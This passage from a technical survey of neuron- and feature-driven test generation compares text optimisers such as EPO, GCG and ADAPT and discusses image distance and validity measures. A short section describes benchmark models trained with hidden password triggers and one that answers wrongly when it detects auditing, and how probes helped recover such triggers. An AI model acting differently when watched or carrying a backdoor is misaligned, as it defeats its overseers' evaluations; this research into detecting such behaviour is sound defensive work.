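The averages may be unreliable because at least some of the recorded maxima must be too low. One corpus example has an activation of 35, although none should exceed 1. In a feature-by-feature comparison, which avoids this problem, EPO beat GPT-4o on 97% of features, and EPO-Inpainting beat plain EPO on 60%.

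The fluency limit is also loose. The "WESTINGTON" text above, with a cross-entropy of 8.69, would pass it, although cross-entropies from different language models are not strictly comparable. GPT-4o probably had many texts rejected at the other end of the range because they were too predictable. GPT-4o's main weakness was that it relied on descriptions that were sometimes wrong. For example, one feature responded mostly to the number 1, but its published description did not make this clear and misled GPT-4o, while EPO found the number.

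The 500 story tasks each begin with a given sentence. In one, a hiker "checked the weather forecast and packed extra water", and the method must edit this so that the model predicts he will reach the summit injured instead of triumphant. EPO produced "He checked the weather meticulously yet chose unsuitable gear." This is a direct attack because the target is an output word. GPT-4o beat EPO on 87.5% of the stories, partly because it could read the target word and write towards it. None of GCG's sentences met the fluency limits.

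EPO's edits were often shortcuts. In 8 of 20 stories that Graham and colleagues checked by hand, it inserted the target word itself. In another case, it was meant to make "rash" a likely description of a healthcare plan, but it produced text about shingles and fever.

The last ten tasks use models trained to misbehave when a hidden trigger appears. Three of these models answer science questions wrongly if the text contains a password. EPO recovered a one-token password in 5.1% of attempts and GCG in 2.5%, and neither recovered a longer one. Getting one word of a three-word password right doesn't change the answer, so partial progress can't guide the search.

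### How reliable the search is

*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026), which is unrelated to the image-testing tool of the same name, measured how often the gradient's ranking is right. Among the gradient's 1,024 highest-ranked tokens, those near the top were hardly more likely to raise the activation than those near the bottom, but the largest gains were concentrated near the top. The gradient also undervalued many useful tokens, mostly punctuation and formatting. As in the toy example, the gradient is therefore reasonable for choosing a shortlist but poor for the final ranking.

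The starting text matters too. In 62% of comparisons, GCG did better starting from text written by a language model than from random tokens, and even runs from the same start ended far apart. This is a problem for a tester who can't choose the seed input.

ADAPT first builds several groups of texts from tokens to which the language model assigns high probability. It then improves them with a mix of gradient-guided and model-generated swaps, keeping the groups separate so that one text that does well early does not displace the rest. On 486 features of Gemma 2 2B, ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG on 70.4% of features and than EPO on 78.6%.

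GCG beat EPO on 63.2% of features in this comparison, while EPO beat GCG on 92.4% in ContextBench. Much of the difference probably comes from how many texts each method could work on. Cardoso and colleagues let GCG improve six texts independently, whereas Graham and colleagues let GCG work on one text at a time and EPO on eight.

Cardoso and colleagues also added a fluency penalty to GCG. Stronger penalties lowered activations, and a moderate one did not make it easier for human raters to see what the feature responds to. The penalty may therefore not be worth using to understand a feature, but test inputs still have to be text the model might plausibly receive.

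A language model can also write the text without a search. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a prompt for writing sentences of 15 to 30 words from a feature's description. This produces natural text, but the low activations from GPT-4o's text in ContextBench show that the result depends heavily on the description.

### What stands in for closeness

With images, a cap on pixel changes limits how far the new input can move from its seed. Text has no single measure that does this job. These made-up edits of "this was a good movie" show why:

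| Edited text | Words changed | Fluent? | Same meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| this was a bad movie | 1 | Yes | No |
| this was a gooPd movie | 1 | No | Yes |
| I really enjoyed that film | All | Yes | Yes |
| the train leaves at noon | All | Yes | No |

Counting edits is the simplest way to measure how far a text has moved from the original. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) try to switch a chosen feature on or off by changing only one token or adding one at the end. This is the nearest equivalent here to driving a neuron under a tight cap. They assume that the difference in meaning between two texts is roughly proportional to the number of edits. The first and third rows of the table are counterexamples, since one edit reverses the meaning and a complete rewording preserves it.

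Fluency measures whether a text is plausible on its own, regardless of the seed. Five people rated 80 texts from ContextBench, and their ratings agreed closely with cross-entropy (a rank correlation of 0.94). That supports using cross-entropy to measure fluency, but a sentence unrelated to the seed can score just as well as a careful edit. Fluency can even conflict with staying close to the seed. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) reports that adding a fluency penalty made optimised prompts worse at matching an original prompt's effect on a model.

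The label assumption depends on similarity of meaning, which is the hardest kind of similarity to measure. HotFlip's word-level limits compare only the old and new words, not the whole sentences. One published example replaces "exudes" with "infuses" in a remark that an actor "exudes none of the charm or charisma" his character needs to interest a wider audience. The words are similar enough to pass, but the sentence no longer quite makes sense. Words with opposite meanings can also have similar embeddings, because they occur in similar sentences.

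ContextBench scores fluency and the strength of the effect, but not distance from the original, even in the story tasks. Its results therefore can't show how much activation a tester could gain with a small edit.

### Activating a feature without causing an error

Most of these experiments stop once the activation has risen. With EPO, for instance, "exmaple" was found to excite a neuron, but that input has no correct answer to check the model's output against. Li and colleagues report that small edits could manipulate features in most settings without notably affecting the language model's own activations, so the model's answer may not change either.

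The password tasks do measure wrong answers, but some of those are doubtful too. EPO sometimes inserted another question before the original one, and a model that answers the inserted question has not necessarily made a mistake.

One result from ContextBench does connect an internal target with wrong answers. Another model in the benchmark answers science questions wrongly when a system log suggests that someone is auditing it. Searching directly for text that caused wrong answers never recovered anything resembling this trigger. Graham and colleagues then trained a probe, a simple classifier that finds the direction in the model's activations that best separates texts with the trigger from texts without it. When EPO drove that direction instead, its texts came much closer to the trigger and caused wrong answers nearly 100% of the time. A well-chosen internal target can therefore be easier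 to pursue than the output, but training this probe required examples of the trigger that the search was meant to find.

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, looked for errors without such help. They tested neuron coverage and related measures on five language models and used them to guide how they altered texts. Guidance from individual neurons increased the number of adversarial texts by only 4.56% according to the abstract, or 3.35% according to the introduction. They also found that texts that cause errors add just 0.32% more coverage than texts with harmless noise, so most of the new activity seems to come from unfamiliar text, whether or not it causes an error.

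## Measuring closeness to the original

Text has no agreed measure of closeness. Images have several, all easy to compute, but they can rank two altered images differently by closeness to the seed. The choice matters because a tester copies the seed's label onto the altered image, so a measure is useful only if a small distance makes that label likely to be right.

### Three distances between images

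Suppose the pixels of an image change by d₁, d₂, …, dₙ. The three usual distances are

L1 = |d₁| + |d₂| + … + |dₙ|

L2 = √(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²)

L∞ = the largest of |d₁|, |d₂|, …, |dₙ|

L1 is the total change, L2 is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, and L∞ is the number that a cap limits. Here are four ways to alter an image of four pixels:

| Alteration | Change to each pixel | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
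|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.4, 0, 0, 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.2, 0, 0, 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| D | 0.1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A and B have the same L1 distance, although A is a faint haze and B is a visible speck, because L1 ignores how the change is spread. A and D have the same L∞ distance because L∞ ignores how many pixels changed. L2 is a compromise that gives large changes extra weight, but A and C have the same L2 distance.

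All three distances ignore where the changed pixels are. Brightening ten pixels by 0.5 gives the same distances whether they are scattered over the background or form a line that closes the top of a 4, so that it looks like a 9. The distances can also be large for a change that a person would hardly notice. Shifting a row of fine stripes sideways by one pixel turns the values 0, 1, 0, 1 into 1, 0, 1, 0, which changes every pixel by the maximum amount.

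L1 and L2 also grow with the size of the image. The largest possible L1 is 784 on MNIST and 783,360 on CIFAR-10, where each image has 3,072 colour values from 0 to 255. L1 distances on the two datasets can be compared only after dividing each by its maximum.

### How close DeepFault's images are

Eniser and colleagues report average distances from the original inputs of L1 = 41.4, L2 = 2.0 and L∞ = 0.1 on MNIST with one target neuron. The L1 distance is 5.3% of the largest possible change.

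Together, the three numbers show how the change is spread over the image. If m pixels all change by the same amount d, then L1 = m·d and L2 = d·√m. Solving for both gives

m = (L1 / L2)² ≈ 430

d = L2² / L1 ≈ 0.097

So it is as if 430 of the 784 pixels had each moved by 0.097, almost exactly the cap of 0.1.

The pixels won't all have moved equally, but the conclusion doesn't depend on that. L2² / L1 is also an average of the changes in which each pixel counts in proportion to how far it moved. No pixel can move by more than 0.1, so for this average to reach 0.097, at most about 7% of the total change can come from pixels that moved by less than half the cap. (The published distances are averages over many images, which makes this approximate.)

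The 350 or so unchanged pixels are probably mostly background. About four fifths of a typical MNIST image is black, and a black pixel cannot get any darker. If the gradient pointed toward darker values for half of the background pixels, those roughly 300 pixels would stay the same.

On MNIST, then, the cap determines how close the images are to the originals, and the choice of neurons has little effect. Randomly chosen neurons gave an L1 of 39.2, an L2 of 1.92 and an L∞ of 0.1, while the three suspiciousness formulas gave L1 distances between 40.3 and 41.5. Eniser and colleagues treat this closeness to the originals as an advantage of DeepFault, but almost any set of neurons would have produced it, because the step size is large enough to push most pixels to the cap.

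The L1 and L2 columns for CIFAR-10 have almost certainly been swapped. With ten target neurons, the table gives an L1 of 179.07 and an L2 of 7,216.6, but L2 can never exceed L1. The largest change to any colour value averaged 15.46, and even if all 3,072 values had changed by that much, L2 would be only 857. Swapping the two figures makes them consistent with each other and with the largest change.

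The swap affects the paper's main claim about closeness. The text gives the average change on CIFAR-10 as less than 0.03% of the possible range, which matches the result of using 179.07 as L1. With the columns exchanged, the average change is 2.35 grey levels, or 0.92% of the range, which agrees with the "less than 1%" in the table's caption. The images are still close to their seeds, but the perturbation is about 40 times as large as stated in the text.

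Eniser and colleagues may well be right that the cap rarely took effect on CIFAR-10. The same calculation as before gives about 1,600 colour values changed by 4.4 grey levels each, far below the cap of 25.5. With the cap rarely limiting the changes, the choice of neurons does affect the distance. After the swap, the average L1 is 6,576 for neurons chosen by Tarantula, 4,988 for random neurons and about 4,820 for those chosen by Ochiai or D*.

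### Measures closer to human vision

A change of 0.1 to a pixel counts the same in L1, L2 and L∞ wherever the pixel is in the image, but people notice the change far more on a plain background than in a busy texture. Researchers therefore also use measures based on patterns of pixels, and some of these measures compare whole sets of images.

| Measure | What it compares | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Structural similarity (SSIM) | An altered image and its seed | 1 if identical, lower if different |
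| Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) | An altered image and its seed | 0 if identical, higher if different |
| Inception score | The altered images with one another | From 1 (worst) to the number of classes |
| Fréchet inception distance (FID) | The set of altered images and a set of real ones | 0 if the sets match, higher if they differ |

SSIM compares two images one small window at a time, for example 11 by 11 pixels, and averages the results. For a window x in the seed and the same window y in the altered image, it is

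SSIM = [(2μₓμᵧ + c₁)(2σₓᵧ + c₂)] / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂)]

Here μ is the average brightness of a window, σ² is its variance, and σₓᵧ is the covariance, which is high when the two windows are bright and dark in the same places. The constants c₁ and c₂ keep the formula from dividing by zero, and are usually 0.0001 and 0.0009 when pixel values run from 0 to 1.

SSIM is sensitive to the kind of change DeepFault makes to images of digits. Brightening half the pixels in a pure black window by 0.1 raises the average to 0.05 and the variance to 0.0025, so SSIM falls to about 0.01, close to the value for unrelated images. In a window that is half black and half white, as at the edge of a stroke, changing half the black pixels and half the white pixels by 0.1 gives an SSIM of 0.99. A person could read the digit in both cases. The low score correctly reflects that noise stands out on a black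 background, but it doesn't mean the noise changes which digit the image shows.

LPIPS uses a neural network to compare the images:

1. Run both images through a network trained to recognise objects.
2. At several layers, take the list of activations at each position in the image and scale it to length 1.
3. Subtract one image's list from the other's, square the differences and multiply each by a weight.
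4. Add these up, average over all positions and sum over the layers.

If the scaled activations at one position are (1, 0) for the seed and (0.6, 0.8) for the altered image, the squared differences are 0.16 and 0.64. With weights of 1 and 0.5, they contribute 0.16 + 0.32 = 0.48. The weights come from experiments in which people judged which of two distorted images looked more like an original.

LPIPS is similar to the objective that Sabour and colleagues used to copy another image's activations. A tester should therefore not compute LPIPS with the network under test, because the measure would penalise the same activations that the method is meant to raise. Even a separate network may respond to adversarial noise that people overlook.

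Neither measure ensures that the original label is still correct for the changed input. Adding a short line can turn a 4 into a 9, but it changes only a few of the windows that SSIM averages over, so the score stays high.

### Measures that compare sets of images

The inception score and FID come from research on image generators, which have no original input to stay close to. Both use Inception, a network trained to classify photographs.

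The inception score is high when the network is confident about each image and the images as a whole cover many classes:

IS = exp( average over images of Σ p(y|x) · log[ p(y|x) / p(y) ] )

where the sum runs over the classes, p(y|x) is the probability the network assigns to class y for image x, and p(y) is the average of these probabilities over all the images. With two classes, a set in which the network is certain that half the images are cats and half are dogs scores 2. If it gives every image a 50% chance of being a cat, the score is 1. If it is certain that every image is a cat, the score is also 1. The seeds don't appear in the formula, so the score says nothing about closeness.

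Hashemifar and colleagues used the Inception Score to compare their pathway method with DeepFault. Both methods scored 1.00, except that DeepFault scored 1.01 when it chose neurons with the Ochiai measure. They describe the images as comparably natural, but 1 is the lowest possible score. It means the measuring network gave practically the same probabilities to every image, which is hard to believe for images from ten different classes. They may have computed the score separately for each image, which always gives exactly 1 because p(y|x) and p(y) are then equal. Either way, the scores can't show whether one method's images are more natural than the other's.

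FID compares the altered images with real ones. It records 2,048 activations from a late layer of Inception for each image and summarises each set by its averages μ and its covariance matrix Σ:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With only one activation, the distance is the squared difference in averages plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If one set has an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, and the other has 5 and 2, the distance is (5 − 3)² + (2 − 1)² = 5.

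FID measures whether altered images resemble real ones as a group, but it does not account for which seed each altered image came from. If a method replaced each 4 with a real 9 from the same test set, and each 9 with a real 4, the set as a whole would be unchanged and FID would be 0, yet every label copied from a seed to its replacement would be wrong. FID also needs thousands of images to estimate its large covariance matrix, while Eniser and colleagues generated 100 per setting.

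### Valid images and correct labels

Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, call an input valid if a person can confidently give it one of the labels the network was built for. A picture of a car is invalid for a network that classifies animals, even though the network will still label it as some animal. A valid input doesn't have to be realistic, since a crudely edited picture of a dog is still recognisable as a dog. Its original label may also no longer be correct, since a 4 that has been changed into a clear 9 is still valid.

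Misclassifying a generated image therefore counts as a genuine failure only if people still recognise the image as belonging to the seed's class.

### Checking validity with a generative model

Asking people about every image is expensive, so Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, automated the first of these checks. They used a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses an image into a short latent code and then rebuilds the image from it. A VAE rebuilds familiar kinds of images well and unfamiliar ones badly. The check works as follows:

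1. Train a VAE on the same images as the network under test.
2. Measure how well it rebuilds ordinary images, and images from a different data set with different classes. For MNIST, the second set consisted of pictures of clothing.
3. Choose the threshold that best separates the two sets.
4. Reject any generated image that falls on the wrong side.

Dola and colleagues applied this check to images from DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic, which analyzes the network's calculations to find inputs that reach new neurons. The check rejected 42% of the images on average, and all of them in the worst case.

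They also found that the rejected images raise neuron coverage. On a small digit classifier with 52 neurons, 100 valid images from DeepXplore activated 36 neurons. Adding 100 invalid images brought the total to 42. A tester who aims for high coverage could therefore favour invalid images. The comparison is a little unfair, though, because the second figure comes from twice as many images, and another 100 valid ones might also have activated new neurons.

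Their remedy is to add the VAE's estimate of how probable an image is to whatever the test generator already maximises, and follow the gradient of both. A neuron-driven method could do the same by increasing

aₙ(x′) + λ · log p(x′)

where aₙ is the target neuron's activation, p(x′) is the VAE's estimate and λ sets the balance. Dola and colleagues report that their version eliminated invalid tests and produced more valid ones. But a search that maximises a VAE's estimate will naturally do well on a check based on a VAE, so this result needs confirmation from people.

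*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) describes a later framework that uses a generative model to check whether an image's features are plausible and a perceptual quality measure to check its pixels. Using both could catch images that pass only one of the checks, but it still offers no guarantee about the label.

### What people saw in the images

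Riccio and Tonella did ask people about images from five test generators. They used each generator to produce images that a network misclassified, 100 for MNIST, 100 for SVHN and 20 for ImageNet. DeepXplore and DLFuzz change pixels directly, while Sinvad and Feature Perturbations change numbers inside a generative model. DeepJanus turns a digit into a line drawing, moves the points that define its curves and converts it back into pixels. All the digit images started as 5s, and all the ImageNet images started as photographs of pizzas.

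Riccio and Tonella showed each image to two of 220 participants recruited online. For digits, participants chose one of the ten classes or said that the image was not a digit. The researchers discarded images when the two participants disagreed about validity.

In the table, "valid" is the share of the remaining images that both people accepted, and "label kept" is the share of those valid images that people still saw as a 5. The "genuine" columns combine the published figures to show how many of the original 100 failures people confirmed.

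| Tool | MNIST: valid | Label kept | Genuine | SVHN: valid | Label kept | Genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81% | 92% | 69 | 77% | 79% | 41 |
| DLFuzz | 100% | 99% | 98 | 96% | 50% | 35 |
| Sinvad | 100% | 58% | 56 | 90% | 9% | 6 |
| Feature Perturbations | 99% | 54% | 50 | 81% | 46% | 28 |
| DeepJanus | 100% | 93% | 89 | 61% | 9% | 4 |

The MNIST results support copying the seed's label when the pixel changes are small. DLFuzz adds faint noise, as DeepFault does, and people confirmed 98 of its 100 failures. DeepXplore did worse because it makes larger changes, and its lighting effect turned some digits almost completely white or black. Riccio and Tonella recommend limiting the total distance from the seed, since small steps can add up to a large change. DeepFault already does this by taking a single capped step.

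Sinvad's results on SVHN show that a generated image can look natural but no longer show the original digit. People accepted 90% of its house numbers as valid, but only 9% of those were still 5s. Most of the supposed failures were images of other digits, which the network may have classified correctly.

The low figure for DLFuzz on SVHN is harder to explain. Faint noise hardly ever changed the label of a handwritten digit, yet half of the valid house numbers lost their label. SVHN photographs are small and blurry, and some include parts of neighbouring digits, so people may have misread many of them before any noise was added. Riccio and Tonella give no results for unaltered photographs, so there is no way to tell.

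On ImageNet, people confirmed 17 of 20 failures for DeepXplore, 19 for DLFuzz, 20 for Feature Perturbations and 5 for Sinvad. DeepJanus could not handle photographs. These figures may be too high, because the survey offered the original class, the network's answer and two general options. Someone unsure what a distorted image showed might have picked "pizza" because it was on the list.

### How well the automatic checks agree with people

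Riccio and Tonella ran the same images through two automatic checks: the method of Dola and colleagues, and SelfOracle, which also uses a VAE but needs no second data set. SelfOracle measures how badly the VAE rebuilds its own training images and sets the threshold so that almost none of them would fail. Riccio and Tonella report that the checks agreed with human judgments 78% of the time on average, which they call a good match.

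That figure looks less impressive given that people judged most of the images valid, so a check that accepts everything would also agree with them most of the time. The last row of this table is calculated from the published counts and averaged over the tools, like the other rows.

| Check | MNIST | SVHN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dola and colleagues | 67% | 70% | 87% |
| SelfOracle | 83% | 76% | 87% |
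| Accept every image | 96% | 81% | 87% |

Accepting everything did better than both checks on MNIST and SVHN. On ImageNet all three are equal, because both checks did accept every image.

Neither check caught most of the invalid images, which could have made it worthwhile despite rejecting some valid ones. Of the 95 images that people judged invalid across the three data sets, the check by Dola and colleagues rejected 40 and SelfOracle rejected 29. Nearly all of those 29 were DeepJanus's black-and-white house numbers, which both checks rejected almost without exception, including the 46 that people could read. On DeepXplore's house numbers, the check by Dola and colleagues rejected 10 of the 16 invalid images and 31 of the 52 valid ones, or about 60% of each.

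The errors on MNIST occur because training digits have a completely black background, so a VAE rebuilds a noisy background badly even when the digit is easy to read. The check by Dola and colleagues rejected 59 of 99 DLFuzz digits that both people had accepted, while SelfOracle rejected none of them. (In another table in the paper, SelfOracle accepted only 85% of DLFuzz's digits, which doesn't fit that result.) DeepFault brightens hundreds of background pixels by up to 0.1, so a check like the one by Dola and colleagues would probably reject many of its images too.

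The estimate that 42% of generated tests are invalid is therefore probably too high if "valid" means that people can recognise the image. Dola and colleagues instead use "valid" to mean that the image could have come from the same source as the training data. By that standard, a digit with a speckled background is invalid even if it is legible. The right standard depends on the purpose of the test. A network that will only read clean scans does not need to cope with such noise, but one that an attacker might target does. Riccio and Tonella accordingly see pixel-changing methods as more relevant to security than to ordinary testing.

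### More accurate networks give more false failures

The share of genuine failures also depends on the network. Suppose a method alters 1,000 images, and 20 of them really change class. A weak network misclassifies 200 of the other 980, and a strong one misclassifies 20. If both networks recognise the new class in the 20 changed images, the tester will wrongly count those as failures too. False failures then make up 9% of the weak network's 220 counted failures and 50% of the strong network's 40.

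Similarly, Riccio and Tonella found in an earlier study that images causing errors were more likely to be invalid when the network was good than when it was poor.

This matters for applying results from small networks to better ones. Eniser and colleagues reported distances and printed a few examples to show that their images stayed close to the originals, but they didn't ask people to label the images. Under a cap of 0.1 on MNIST, most images probably keep their labels, given how well DLFuzz did. This is less certain for CIFAR-10, because its images are as small as SVHN's and people may find some of them hard to identify even before a tester changes them. Showing people the seeds along with the altered images would help determine whether an image was hard to identify from the start or became so when it was altered.

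## Closeness against failures found

How many failures a tester finds depends on how far the inputs may move, even when every altered input keeps its label. The two-pixel network makes this easy to calculate. At the seed (0.6, 0.5), class A leads class B by 0.1. Driving h2 under a cap of ε darkens pixel a by ε and brightens pixel b by ε, which lowers A's score by 3ε and raises B's by 4.5ε. A's lead becomes

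0.1 − 7.5ε

so the answer flips once the cap passes 0.0133. A tester who sets the cap at 0.01 finds no failure here, and one who sets it at 0.02 finds one.

Other seeds flip at other caps:

| Seed | A's lead | Smallest cap that flips the answer |
|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.6) | 0.05 | 0.007 |
| (0.6, 0.5) | 0.10 | 0.013 |
| (0.7, 0.5) | 0.45 | 0.060 |
| (0.8, 0.5) | 0.80 | 0.107 |

On these four seeds, the failure rate is 25% at a cap of 0.01, 50% at 0.05, 75% at 0.1 and 100% at 0.15. Driving both neurons, by contrast, lowers A's lead by just 0.5ε, so only the first seed fails at 0.15. Because the failure rate depends on the cap, two methods are comparable only at the same cap.

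### Drawing the curve

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, argue that robustness tests should report the whole curve, because curves for different networks can cross. They took networks trained to resist attacks and changed the cap on distance from the original input from the value a standard leaderboard uses. On CIFAR-10, 17 of the networks moved at least five places in the ranking under L2. On ImageNet, all ten moved at least two places under L∞. Two methods of generating tests could also swap places as the cap changes.

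Running a method again for every cap is slow. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes a shortcut that uses binary search to find the smallest cap at which each image fails, then counts how many of those smallest caps fall below any given cap. This assumes that an image that fails at one cap also fails at every larger one. A single long step can break that assumption by carrying the image through a region of wrong answers and out the other side.

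DeepFault doesn't need the shortcut because it computes its gradient at the seed, where the cap has no effect. A tester could compute the gradient once, cut the step back to 20 caps and run the network on the 20 resulting images. Eniser and colleagues left other caps and step sizes to future work, so each of their published failure rates covers only one combination of the two. On CIFAR-10, where the cap rarely took effect, varying the step size and plotting failures against the distance the images actually moved makes more sense.

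For attacks with no cap on distance, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends the mean or median distance at which images fail as a single-number summary of the curve. For the four seeds above, the mean is 0.047. If every image eventually fails, the mean equals the area under the curve showing the share of images still classified correctly. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) warns that this area depends on the network's accuracy before the attack and so can't fairly compare networks that start at different levels. The warning matters less here because neuron-driven methods begin with seeds that the network classifies correctly, so all their curves start at zero failures.

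### Three ways to count failures

The failure rate doesn't distinguish between kinds of error. If a network misclassifies 80 of 100 altered images, the tester may have found 80 examples of one weakness, such as mistaking 4s for 9s, or many different weaknesses. SUNTest counts distinct fault types, which separates these cases. This count also depends on the cap. Under a tight cap, an image may reach only its nearest wrong class, while a looser cap brings other classes within range. A method that stops at an image's first error won't record the others. Neither Eniser and colleagues nor Hashemifar and colleagues report fault types.

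Hashemifar and colleagues report a third measure in their abstract, the fault detection rate, which is the share of misclassified altered images that also activated the target pathway. Their best figure, 96.75%, is therefore not a failure rate. The failure rates below come from the paper's accuracy tables. All figures are averages over six networks and three settings for the number of target neurons.

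| Method and formula | Failed images that activated the targets | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-stage ascent, Tarantula | 96.75% | 67% |
| DeepFault, Ochiai | 89.90% | 28% |
| Multi-stage ascent, Ochiai | 61% | 73% |
| DeepFault, Tarantula | 34% | 38% |

For both methods, the formula with the better fault detection rate caused fewer errors, so which formula is better depends on the measure. The main comparison of 96.75% with 89.90% also makes the methods look close, although multi-stage ascent with Tarantula caused more than twice as many errors as DeepFault with Ochiai.

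The fault detection rate does not depend on how many failures there are. On CIFAR_3, DeepFault with Ochiai made the network misclassify fewer than 1% of the altered images, yet it scored 100% because those few images all activated the targets. The measure does give some information about whether errors and target activations occur together. Dividing by all the generated images instead of only the failed ones would keep that information and give DeepFault less than 1% in this case.

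### How far the multi-stage images moved

The improvement in failure rate is large and consistent. On CIFAR-10 with Tarantula, the worst multi-stage result was 59% and DeepFault's best was 58%. But the images also moved further. These are the average distances on MNIST for neurons chosen with Barinel, with pixel values from 0 to 255:

| Method | L1 | L2 | L∞ | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFault | 6,023 | 334 | 25.4 | 46.9 |
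| Multi-stage ascent | 12,261 | 618 | 45.8 | 50.0 |

Across the three formulas, the multi-stage method's L1 was 1.4 to 2.2 times DeepFault's, and its L∞ was 44 to 47 against about 25, or roughly 0.18 against 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the four-seed example, raising the cap from 0.10 to 0.18 increases the failure rate from 75% to 100% with no change of method. Some of the gain on MNIST probably also comes from allowing larger changes to the images, but the published figures don't show how much. Hashemifar and colleagues conclude that DeepFault's images are of higher quality, although they call the two comparable in their introduction.

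Multi-stage ascent's gain over DeepFault is larger on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. With Ochiai, the average failure rate on CIFAR-10 was 79% for multi-stage ascent and 21% for DeepFault, compared with 67% and 36% on MNIST. But the only image-quality measures the paper reports for CIFAR-10 are inception scores and FID. Neither compares an image with its own seed, so these results don't show how much closeness was lost in producing the extra failures.

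The multi-stage method also had more chances to find a failure, because it checks the network's answer after every round, while DeepFault checks only once. If the 0.006 limit on MNIST applies to each step, a pixel needs at least 30 steps to move by 0.18, so the average image went through at least that many.

### A weaker DeepFault than the original

Another difficulty with this comparison is that when Hashemifar and colleagues ran DeepFault on networks with the same layers and reported accuracies, it performed much worse than Eniser and colleagues had reported. This table gives the failure rates with Ochiai and ten target neurons, or ten per layer for multi-stage ascent.

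| Network | DeepFault, original paper | DeepFault, re-run | Multi-stage ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST_1 | 80% | 32% | 59% |
| MNIST_2 | 77% | 31% | 65% |
| MNIST_3 | 87% | 22% | 76% |
| CIFAR_1 | 84% | 52% | 68% |
| CIFAR_2 | 53% | 38% | 80% |
| CIFAR_3 | 12% | 1% | 75% |

By the original figures, DeepFault beats multi-stage ascent on four of the six networks. These include all three MNIST networks, where its images also stayed closer to their seeds. Multi-stage ascent keeps a clear lead on CIFAR_2 and CIFAR_3.

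Eniser and colleagues used only 100 images per setting, whereas the re-run used every test image that the network classified correctly, more than 9,500 for each MNIST network. Chance could shift a result from 100 images by seven or eight points, but hardly by 50. The re-run also used newly written software and ordinary ReLU instead of leaky ReLU. Its DeepFault images moved an L1 distance of 6,023, which is 23.6 when pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1. Eniser and colleagues reported about 41 under the same cap. Neither paper explains why the re-run's DeepFault took a weaker step. *Evaluating the Evaluators* lists inconsistent implementations among the main reasons why published comparisons of attacks are unreliable, and this looks like an example.

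### More target neurons, smaller changes

The number of target neurons, k, also affects closeness, though a tester may choose it for other reasons. On CIFAR-10, DeepFault's images stayed closer to the originals as k rose. The distances below are averages over the three networks and three formulas. The L1 and L2 columns are ordered so that L1 is the larger, because an L1 distance can't be smaller than the matching L2 distance. The last column gives the failure rate for one network and one formula.

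| k | L1 | L2 | L∞ | Failure rate, CIFAR_1 with Tarantula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7,217 | 179 | 15.5 | 80% |
| 20 | 5,897 | 145 | 12.5 | 80% |
| 30 | 5,074 | 125 | 10.7 | 82% |
| 40 | 4,579 | 113 | 9.9 | 86% |
| 50 | 4,273 | 105 | 9.2 | 76% |

From ten targets to fifty, all three distances fall by 40 to 41%. The change covers about as much of the image as before, but it is fainter everywhere. That is what one would expect from averaging gradients that partly cancel. If all the gradients pointed the same way, their mean would be as long with fifty neurons as with ten. If they were unrelated and equally long, the length of the mean would shrink in proportion to 1/√k, which gives

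√(10/50) ≈ 0.45

The observed ratio is 0.59, so the gradients behave more like unrelated gradients than identical ones. On MNIST, where most pixels reached the cap anyway, L1 fell only from 41.4 with one target to 40.3 with ten.

On CIFAR_1, k hardly affects the number of failures. But if Tarantula's distances followed the average, choosing fifty neurons produced nearly as many failures as choosing ten while moving the inputs only three fifths as far, which is a better result. On CIFAR_3, Tarantula's failure rate fell from 38% to 27%, and the smaller distance may fully explain the drop. A tester could check this by scaling every perturbation to the same length before running the network.

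With Ochiai, multi-stage ascent's average failure rate on CIFAR-10 rose from 74% with ten target neurons per layer to 83% with fifty, while DeepFault's fell from 30% to 14% in the same re-run. Hashemifar and colleagues attribute this to the layer-by-layer procedure. But their objective adds up the activations in a layer instead of averaging them, so using more neurons may have raised the failure rate by moving the images further from the originals. Measuring that distance for each number of targets would settle the question.

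### Fixed caps and penalties

With a fixed cap, the tester knows in advance the most that any pixel can change in any image, but many images move further than they need to. Under a cap of 0.1, the seed (0.6, 0.5) moves 7.5 times as far as the flip requires. A tester can reduce the excess by scaling back each successful perturbation until the answer is about to revert.

The tester can instead subtract a penalty for distance from the activation. In the two-pixel network, this could mean maximising

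h2 − λ(dₐ² + d_b²)

where dₐ and d_b are the changes to the two pixels. Setting the derivatives to zero gives dₐ = −1/(2λ) and d_b = 1/λ, and A's lead falls by 5.75/λ. With λ = 50, pixel a darkens by 0.01, pixel b brightens by 0.02, and the seed (0.6, 0.5) fails. With λ = 100, the changes are half as large and the answer stays A.

The right λ differs from seed to seed. The seed (0.7, 0.5) fails only if λ is below 12.8. Setting λ = 10 makes both seeds fail, but it moves the first seed almost six times as far as necessary. The right λ also depends on the neuron's scale. If another network computed the same thing with h2 twice as large, λ would have to double to keep the images where they were. With a penalty, the tester therefore can't control the distance directly or guarantee a limit on it.

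### Sets of best compromises

Each value of λ favours one balance between closeness and failures found, so a tester may prefer to collect a Pareto front, as EPO does for text. The front contains the results that no other result dominates. One result dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one.

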